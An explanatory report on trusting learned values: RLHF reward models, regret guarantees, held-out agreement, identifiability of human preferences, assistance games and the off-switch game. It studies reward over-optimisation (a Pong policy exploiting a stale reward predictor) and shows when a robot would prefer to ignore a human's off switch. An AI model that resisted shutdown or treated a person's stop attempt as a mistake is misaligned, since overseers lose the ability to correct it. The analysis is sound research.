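# Provable guarantees and agreement with human judgement as grounds for trusting learned values

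## Two reasons to trust what a machine has learned about human values

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, comparisons, ratings or statements, so that a machine can act on it. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer could try to define the goal using the robot's sensor readings, but a rule simple enough to write would often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Most people can still tell a good scrambled egg from a bad one, and a machine can learn from their judgements.

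The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a language model the format of a helpful answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

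Nobody has a correct list of human values to check a machine's learned values against, so people need some other reason to trust them. One possible reason is a proof that the learning method comes close to the right values whenever certain assumptions hold. Another is that the learned values matched human judgement on cases the developers kept out of training. Researchers disagree about how much trust each reason justifies.

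### From comparisons to a deployed assistant

The developers of an assistant that answers questions in text, for example, start with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model behaves according to a policy, the rule by which a person or machine chooses actions in each situation. Here the policy gives every possible reply to a prompt some probability. The starting model's policy is called the base policy, and it later serves as the point of comparison.

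The developers then collect human judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which they draw two replies to the same prompt from the base policy and a person picks the better one. The choice can depend on tone, as in Lambert's example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single quick run-through. The replies give nearly the same advice, and few people could write a rule for the difference in tone.

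Next comes the reward model. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, and it serves as the formal stand-in for values. A reward model is a trained network that predicts which outputs people would prefer, and developers use it as the learned reward function. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how the two are connected, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

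$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The predicted choice between two replies depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the difference is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either reply. If it is one, the person picks the higher-reward reply about 73% of the time, and if it is three, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards.

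To fit the network, developers adjust it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred reply two points above the other, but about 2.1 if it scores it two points below, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit.

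Bradley-Terry is an example of a human model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does, including errors. In the plain formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows, but real raters sometimes make mistakes even on obvious cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore amended it by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

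With the reward model in hand, the developers change the policy so that its replies score higher. They rarely let it chase the score freely. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the usual objective, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

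Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over replies drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply is under the new policy than under the base policy. Two identical policies have a KL of zero. If the new policy always gives one particular reply that the base policy gave one time in a hundred, the KL for that prompt is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6.

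Finally the developers deploy the policy, and users bring prompts that nobody chose for training.

The proxy reward, here $\hat r$, is the one the developers optimise. The true reward is the one people care about, and nobody can observe it directly. Regret is how much true reward people lose because the machine follows a given policy instead of the best one. If the best policy would earn 10 units of true reward per conversation and the deployed one earns 7, regret is 3, however high the proxy scores are.

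### What a proof offers and what a test score offers

The formal reason to trust learned values is a theorem that if assumptions $A$ hold, then regret is at most some bound, usually with a stated probability. In this report, a guarantee is a theorem of this kind with all its assumptions stated.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a theorem of this kind for the process just described. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and reply, and that people choose as Bradley-Terry predicts. They also need coverage: roughly, the data must include enough comparisons that bear on the replies the best policy would give. Given $n$ comparisons, they construct a policy whose regret, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is at most a constant times

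$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. More features to learn, or a demand for greater certainty, raise it.

The policy with this bound is cautious and lowers the scores of replies that resemble little in the data. Zhu and colleagues also examine a greedy policy, which uses the best-fitting reward weights and always chooses the highest-scoring reply. Under the same assumptions, they find cases where its expected regret is at least 0.1 no matter how many comparisons it learns from. The estimated weights do converge to the true ones, but the theorem measures that convergence along the directions in which the compared replies differed. A kind of reply that rarely came up can keep a badly wrong score, and the greedy policy may choose it, so a reward model that is accurate by this measure does not by itself ensure low regret.

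The formal ground leaves open whether $A$ is true. If $A$ fails even slightly, the theorem gives no bound without a further result about small failures. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge one gap. They hold the features fixed, while the developers of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, could keep training them with the rest of the network. The Bradley-Terry assumption is also open to doubt. Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF, and a rater who favours long replies regardless of content is not reporting a difference in true reward.

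The empirical ground has a different shape: the learned values matched people on a given share of unseen cases. This share is held-out agreement. With $m$ comparisons kept out of training, in each of which a person preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, it is

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,i : \hat r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > \hat r(x_i, y_{l,i})\,\}$$

If the reward model ranks 750 of 1,000 held-out pairs as the person did, held-out agreement is 75%. The calculation requires no theory of why people choose as they do, and it works for a network of any size. Christiano and colleagues used held-out data to guard against memorising the training set, not to certify the finished system. For each of their reward predictors, they held out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37%, and tuned training to keep the loss on those comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

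A test score estimates how well the reward model will do on further comparisons from the same source, but doesn't directly measure its performance on other sources. Results can be uneven even within a single family of tasks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment on nine Atari games in which the learned reward could be compared with the true reward, the game's own score. The learned reward tracked the score well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, so good results on the first three games would have been a poor reason to trust the method on the other three.

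Held-out comparisons can provide evidence against $A$. If people pick the lower-scoring reply far more often than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, something in the assumptions or the fit is wrong. Good agreement is much weaker evidence for $A$, because it is measured on sampled cases, and the guarantee matters most for cases that weren't sampled.

### How a system leaves the tested cases behind

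Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which people taught or tested the values and those in which the machine uses them. It can arise entirely from outside the system, for example when developers collect comparisons on short factual questions but users bring medical worries or long programming jobs. Leike and colleagues point out that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on. They add that a reward model must also be accurate about situations the machine has never visited, so that training can steer the machine towards the good ones and away from the bad.

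The other cause is the optimisation pressure of training, meaning how hard the system searches for outputs that the learned reward scores highly. Suppose a reward model scores one reply in a thousand far too high. A test on 200 held-out pairs contains 400 replies, and there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them is a bad one. Even if one appears, the agreement figure barely moves. A system that searches 10,000 candidates for the highest score will find about ten of these replies and very probably choose one. The reward model is just as accurate as it was in the test, but the system selects replies for their high scores.

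Christiano and colleagues ran into a version of this in Pong. Normally they kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained, so that the reward predictor could be trained on each new kind of behaviour. When they collected comparisons only at the start, the predictor captured part of the true reward, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. This happened because the policy's behaviour had changed in ways that the early comparisons did not cover. Human error cannot explain the failure, since the comparisons in these runs came from a program that read the game's score.

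This is why the objective above includes a KL penalty. Lambert describes the reward signal as at best a proxy, which is prone to over-optimisation and needs regularisation, meaning something to restrain the optimiser. Staying near the base policy keeps most replies close to the kind that people compared. However, the policy also misses any improvement that lies further away, and a small average divergence still allows rare replies that are very bad.

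### Where the two grounds came from

The formal approach is the older of the two. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal, and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a bound on regret does not always require knowing the true values. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but it stops after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs close to the expert's under that function.

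Stuart Russell later turned this into a programme for the field. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he proposes to define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it. Researchers would then gradually make the theory more realistic. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he reports a result of this kind for assistance games, in which a robot helps a person whose reward function it does not know. The result is that the robot's value to the person is never negative, given certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs. It depends heavily on those assumptions, as Zhu and colleagues' result did on theirs.

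Reward modelling from comparisons began as an engineering answer to the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They judged success by watching, because no reward function for a backflip existed. Leike and colleagues later turned the approach into a research agenda and asked how anyone would know whether it had worked. Their answer includes both testing on held-out data and theoretical guarantees, along with careful design, interpretability and formal verification. In 2018 they saw a "dire lack" of theoretical guarantees for the popular deep networks. They also pointed out that if developers verify a system against a learned specification, the proof justifies trust in the system only as far as the specification is accurate.

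### Requiring proof and predicting disaster

A demand for proof can rest on the moral claim that, given what is at stake, nobody should let a powerful system act on learned values until someone has proved that the result will be good. It can also rest on the prediction that catastrophe is close to inevitable without such a proof. A person can accept either claim without the other. For example, an inspector may refuse to open a bridge without load calculations and still expect most bridges built without them to stand.

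The argument for the prediction is roughly that a sufficiently powerful system will change the world a great deal, for better or worse, and that human values are intricate enough to make mistakes in learning them dangerous. On this view, most values that are almost right lead to bad results when a machine pursues them hard enough, and no finite set of tests can rule them all out. The argument is strong for a machine that maximises one fixed reward function without limit, but weaker for designs that stay close to a base policy or keep asking people for fresh comparisons. Optimists add that the same faults should appear first in weaker systems, where people can survive them and fix the cause. The reply is that a proxy may track true reward well while a system is weak and stop doing so only once the system can find the loopholes. In that case, a long clean record is evidence mainly about weak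 systems. Much of the disagreement depends on whether dangerous failures give early warning.

The moral claim does not depend on the prediction, because even a modest chance of an irreversible loss may justify a very high standard of evidence. One objection is that delay is harmful too, partly because people would go without whatever help a powerful system could give with other dangers.

To prove that a system will be beneficial, someone must first turn that claim into a mathematical statement, an informal step in which people can make mistakes. Narrower results about error or regret, like the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, are more realistic to prove, but each comes with its own $A$. Anyone who insists on proof therefore also needs a standard for accepting $A$, and where $A$ describes how people choose, that standard has to rest on observing people.

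## Why behaviour alone does not determine values

If researchers could record without error what a person chose in every possible situation, they would know the person's policy completely but might still not know the person's reward function. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would fully determine the reward function and, if not, what ambiguity would remain.

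Some ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every reward, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Someone who values four outcomes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the same best choices as someone who values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two scales differ only in their unit and zero point.

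A reward function of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If a person cares about nothing, every action is equally good to them, including whatever the researchers saw, so no amount of observation can rule this out. An algorithm that always identified such a person would misclassify some people who do care about something, because the indifferent person might act exactly as they do.

### What rational behaviour leaves open

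More troublesome ambiguities remain even if the person always acts to get the most reward over time. Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions fit such a person in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. As Amin and Singh restate the result, a reward function $R$ fits an observed policy $\pi$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0$$

$P_\pi$ and $P_a$ give the probability of moving from each state to each other state, under the policy and under action $a$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. The condition means that the person could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the usual policy. A whole region of reward functions satisfies these inequalities. To pick one, Ng and Russell suggested favouring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms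 the alternatives by the widest margin. This makes the problem solvable, but the behaviour does not show that the person's own reward function has that property.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly what several kinds of data leave open. One ambiguity that observed policies always leave is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ to

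$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. The new reward function adds a bonus of 4.5 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. A reader would think the person had strong feelings about kitchens. But the penalty for leaving one step later is discounted to 4.5, so the visit adds nothing overall. Staying longer delays that penalty, but each extra step in the kitchen adds a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the gain. Every plan from the same starting point changes by the same total, so the person behaves as before.

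Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves still more open. If a commuter always takes the train, the bus must be worse for her, but it could be slightly worse or unbearable. A commuter whose choices vary gives more away. Under the usual model, called Boltzmann rationality, better actions are more probable but not certain, and Bradley-Terry is the version for two options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which sets the machine-learning work beside a parallel literature in economics, gives the relation

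$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as usual afterwards. If the commuter takes the train nine times in ten, the difference is the logarithm of 9, about 2.2. However, $Q$ mixes what she wants with what she expects. She may like trains, or she may believe, perhaps wrongly, that the bus is always late. Behaviour alone does not separate the two, and the two fields have added different assumptions to get round this. Sometimes researchers can treat the reward as known, for example 1 for a server who wins the game and 0 for one who loses, and work out the beliefs instead.

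Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Most of these ambiguities are harmless when a machine only has to compute the best policy in the environment where it learned, though they can matter in a new environment. The ambiguity left by error-free comparisons is an exception. If a person ranks outcomes A, B and C without error, the ranking doesn't show whether she would prefer B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. If she makes more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, the frequency of her mistakes shows how far apart the values are. Comparisons with mistakes can therefore reveal more than error-free ones, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

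Watching the same person in more environments, such as a driver on several kinds of terrain, removes much of the remaining ambiguity. Amin and Singh show that a learner that can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to recover any non-constant reward function, up to scale and an added constant. Their proof assumes that the person acts optimally in every environment.

Many people seem to discount hyperbolically, which means they put extra weight on immediate rewards. In a simple version, a person divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. If she can have 6 units of pleasure tonight or 10 units of well-being tomorrow, she compares 6 with 5 and takes the pleasure. A day earlier, she would have compared 3 with 3.3 and preferred to wait. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*,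 Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that the behaviour of people who discount in ways like this generally contains too little information to identify the policy that would be best for them.

### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of rationality altogether. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $p$ is a planner and $R$ is a reward function. The planner is a very general human model that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and weakness of will. A pair fits the person if $p(R)=\dot\pi$, where $\dot\pi$ is the policy the person actually follows. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the learner already knows $\dot\pi$ perfectly, so more observation could not help.

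Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. The proof takes one line: let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Without some assumption about the planner, then, behaviour rules out no reward function at all. Statistics gives no way round this. To find how probable some behaviour is given a person's values, a statistician has to average over planners,

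$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p} P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

and the sum is undefined until someone supplies $P(p)$, a prior belief about how people plan.

The cost of not knowing can be large. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines that observe a corrupted reward. Write $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ when $R$ is the true reward. Whatever policy $\pi$ the machine follows,

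$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s)$$

For some reward function, the machine's regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. For example, suppose that policies can earn anything from −10 to 10 under $R$, so the worst possible regret is 20. If the machine's policy earns $x$ under $R$, its regret is $10-x$ when $R$ is the true reward. When the true reward is $-R$, the same policy earns $-x$ out of a possible 10, so its regret is $10+x$. The two regrets add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more. Since $R$ and $-R$ both fit the behaviour under some planner, the machine cannot rule out either. The theorem covers only the worst case and does not give the probability that it will happen.

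### Cake every evening

Suppose a woman says she wants to lose weight but eats a slice of cake every evening. A machine learns from 300 of these evenings, and its developers keep another 65 for testing. At least three explanations fit her behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for skipping | Planner | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves cake | +1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Eats |
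| Cake is bad for her by her own values | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Eats |
| She doesn't care either way | 0 | 0 | Eats cake whatever the rewards are | Eats |

All three explanations predict the 65 test evenings correctly, and they would do equally well on any number of further evenings. But they differ in what the machine should do for her: it should always keep cake in the house if she loves it, and stop buying it if it is bad for her by her own values. Over 30 evenings, 30 slices are worth 30 units of true reward on the first explanation and −30 on the second, so perfect agreement with her behaviour does not determine even the sign of the reward.

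Armstrong and Mindermann construct pairs like these for any policy and call them degenerate. The greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and they pair it with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and they pair it with the negative of that reward. The indifferent planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward is, and they pair it with a reward of zero.

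A negative reward for cake fits an ordinary explanation of why a person eats it every evening, which is that she wants to be lighter but gives in to temptation. It also fits the explanation that she reliably does the opposite of what she values, though that sounds absurd.

One could then vary the situation, as Amin and Singh recommend for rational people. Suppose the machine offers at breakfast to cancel that evening's cake, and she accepts, though she still eats cake on evenings when it made no offer. Most people would conclude that she has trouble resisting cake, which fits hyperbolic discounting. But she could also be rational, and enjoy both accepting offers at breakfast and eating cake at night. The new observation refutes the claim that she wants cake at every hour, but other pairs of reward and decision procedure still fit her behaviour, including some with opposite rewards. Armstrong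 and Mindermann consider this ambiguity worse than those that arise with rational people because watching the person in many tasks may not remove it.

### Whether simplicity can decide

An enjoyment of accepting offers at breakfast looks contrived, and scientists normally prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not rule out the degenerate pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

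A program for any pair that fits needs only a short addition to produce the policy, since it just has to apply the planner to the reward function. Another short addition turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, this addition is an instruction to ignore the reward and return the policy. Suppose the shortest program that produces a fitting pair is a million bits long and the two additions together take at most 200 bits. Each degenerate pair then has a program of at most 1,000,200 bits, so no fitting pair, including the true one, can have a program more than 200 bits shorter.

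Behaviour does not determine the sign of the reward either, for a similar reason. If $(p,R)$ fits the behaviour, then so does $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that negates the reward function it receives and then does what $p$ would do. The two negations cancel and take very little code, so the two pairs have almost the same complexity.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes many pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions lengthen a program by no more than an intuitively small constant. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A language designed to favour the true pair would be little help in practice, because its designer would already have to know which pair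 that was.

The size of the constant matters more. The usual way to turn complexity into probability halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit, so a pair 10 bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. If the true pair were 10 bits shorter than its negative, we could pick the right sign with some confidence by preferring the simpler pair. The theorem allows this, but it also allows the negative to be shorter. In a language with equally short commands for "highest" and "lowest", the greedy account with +1 for cake and the anti-greedy account with −1 would be about the same length. One reviewer of an earlier draft for NeurIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, complained that the constant could be large and asked for an upper limit on it. The reviewer still considered the simplicity argument the main new contribution, because Everitt and colleagues had already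 proved the regret bound.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and suggest that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. They argue for this but do not prove it. Their evidence includes an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of every such bias in every situation, while the degenerate pairs need none of this detail because they treat either all of a person's choices as mistakes or none of them.

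This part of the argument is weaker, because people's behaviour may really come from something like values and a flawed planner. The shortest program for the behaviour might then use the true pair to produce it. Detailed information about biases would add no complexity if the program already needed it to predict what people do. Nobody has shown whether this is so, and the negated pair would be close in complexity to the true pair either way.

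Changing the measure of complexity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting running time as well as length, but the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

### What people say about their own mistakes

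The woman in the example also says that she wants to lose weight, which most people would count as evidence about her values. Formally, speech is another kind of behaviour, and all three explanations are consistent with what she says. She may say it because her friends approve, or out of habit. To use her words as evidence, the learner has to assume that what people say about their own mistakes tends to be true.

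Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for caution about relying on people's own accounts of their values and rationality. The order of questions in a survey can change how people describe their values. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People's judgements of their own rationality therefore depend partly on how others present the issue.

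These findings show that such statements are unreliable in some cases, but they don't show that the statements are worthless. If the learner assumes only that people who regret the same choice for years are right about it more often than not, it becomes less likely that the woman simply loves cake. Few people would object to that assumption, but it is still an assumption about how speech relates to values, and no record of what she says and eats could confirm it.

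Evidence about values might also come from the process behind the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. Because her reasoning differs, someone who could inspect it might be able to tell which she wanted. They would first have to know what each part of the reasoning stood for, which is very hard to establish in a human brain.

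### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in what they call normative assumptions. These concern the reward function or the planner, and nobody can deduce them from observation alone, but they direct the learner towards sensible ways of dividing behaviour into values and mistakes. The assumption about long-standing regret is an example. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, so observation and a preference for simplicity cannot explain that agreement, and people must already rely on some normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

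They connect the result to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. *The Specification Trap* (2025) uses the same argument against the remedy. It argues that even the assumption in assistance games that a person has a utility function is a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) finds such commitments earlier in the process, when developers choose which of infinitely many possible comparisons to ask people to make. That choice already requires a view of what values are and how they fit together. Both papers give reasons to state the assumptions openly, but neither they nor the theorems show that all sets of assumptions are equally good.

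*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people weigh their own interests against those of others, concludes that researchers can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail and with well-calibrated uncertainty. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, despite the apparent conflict, if the researchers assume a form for people's utilities and a rule that links utility to choice. They can then use the data to determine the remaining parameters and to test whether one assumed form predicts better than another, but they cannot establish from the data that the part labelled utility is what people value and the rest is error.

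Held-out agreement has the same limit. The machine's predictions depend on the planner and the reward function together, so agreement tests the combination $p(R)$. The machine's own actions, however, depend on $R$ alone. Suppose developers reverse the sign in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the model predicts that people will usually pick the worse reply. When they fit it to the same comparisons, they get exactly the negative of the original rewards. The reversed model gives every human choice the same probability as before, so it predicts held-out choices equally well.

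A proof has the same problem, because it needs a model of how people choose as a premise. Given suitable coverage, someone could prove a theorem like that of Zhu and colleagues from the reversed formula, with an equally tight bound on regret. Everyone would rightly reject that premise, but the reason for rejecting it is a normative assumption that people usually choose what they think is better.

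Realistic disputes are less extreme and harder to settle. If raters favour long replies, one learner may conclude that they value length and another that length misleads them, yet both may predict the same choices. Better psychology can narrow the options, but Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They conclude that any model of human behaviour that people can write down in practice will be wrong to some degree.

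## What guarantees assume about people, and how wrong the assumption can be

Every practical human model is wrong to some degree, so the worth of a guarantee depends on how well it holds despite the model's errors. The best-known research programme on such guarantees began by assuming idealised people, which makes it fairly easy to see what the human model contributes.

### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts alone while a machine watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaced this with a two-player cooperative game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The person knows a parameter $\theta$ that determines her reward function. The robot doesn't, but both players know the prior, the probability distribution from which $\theta$ was drawn. At each step both see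 the state of the world $s$, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and receive the same reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. Because the robot's payoff is the person's reward, a robot that learns she wants coffee every morning has a reason to bring her some and no reason to get coffee for itself.

A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the person's expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding one reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole situation, and that the robot can play its part by tracking only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. If the prior is right and both players follow the solution, the robot helps as much as its abilities and information allow. The proof uses an imagined coordinator who sets both policies in advance, and the researchers concede that nobody can programme people this way.

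Another of their theorems concerns teaching. In their example, a person makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and at first the robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. If only her own output counted, her best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02, over one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that assumes she picks whatever is best in isolation will infer from two staples that $\theta$ is below a half, estimate it at 0.25 and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will infer that $\theta$ is exactly a half and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own output but gains her 4.1 on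 the robot's.

In the solution to this game, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A person who understands the robot therefore has a reason to violate its assumptions about how people act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in simulated grid navigation with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters. Demonstrations chosen to teach the robot led to lower regret than expert demonstrations. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed that the person's choices were moderately noisy. If it assumed the choices were purely random, it learned nothing, and if it assumed they were nearly perfect, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

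### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which earns $U$, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also tell her what it intends and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

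Suppose the robot gives an 80% probability to $U=10$ and a 20% probability to $U=-30$. Acting at once has an expected value of $8-6=2$. If she is rational, she stops the robot exactly when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth 8. Write $\Delta$ for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options, here 6. The paper's first theorem is that with a rational person

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}\;\ge\;0$$

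In the example, the two terms are 8 and 6. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad. The robot gains from waiting because her decision depends on $U$, so it would gain nothing from a switch that tripped at random.

Real people press the wrong button sometimes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a noisily rational person, who allows the action with probability

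$$\pi^H(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ measures how error-prone she is. She almost never makes a mistake when it is near zero, and chooses almost at random when it is very high. With $T=10$, waiting in the example is worth about 5.6, still well above the 2 from acting without asking. With $T=100$, she would stop the good action about 48% of the time and allow the terrible one about 43% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 1.6, so the robot's best option is to act without asking.

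If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a second theorem gives the trade-off exactly:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

The derivative is the rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty favours waiting, provided her decisions track $U$. The paper's example of the opposite case is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. If the car expects the trip to be worth 10 and the toddler would press the stop button half the time for no reason, the derivative is zero and $\Delta$ is $-5$, so ignoring the button would be sensible. A robot that is certain of $U$ has a reason to defer only to someone who never makes a mistake.

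Designers can't avoid this problem by making the robot extremely unsure of everything. In the paper's simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but reduces the value it produces, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Moving the theory towards real people

An obvious objection to these results is that most of the difficulty lies in meeting their premises. The prior has to give some probability to the truth, the person has to have something like a utility function, and the robot has to know how her behaviour depends on it. Suppose the designers in the example overlook the harmful possibility and build a robot that is certain $U$ is 10. With a perfectly rational person it gains nothing by waiting, and with anyone else it prefers to act at once. If the true value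 is $-30$, she will try to stop it, but the robot will treat her attempt as a mistake. The theorems still correctly describe the robot's incentives given its belief, but the belief is wrong.

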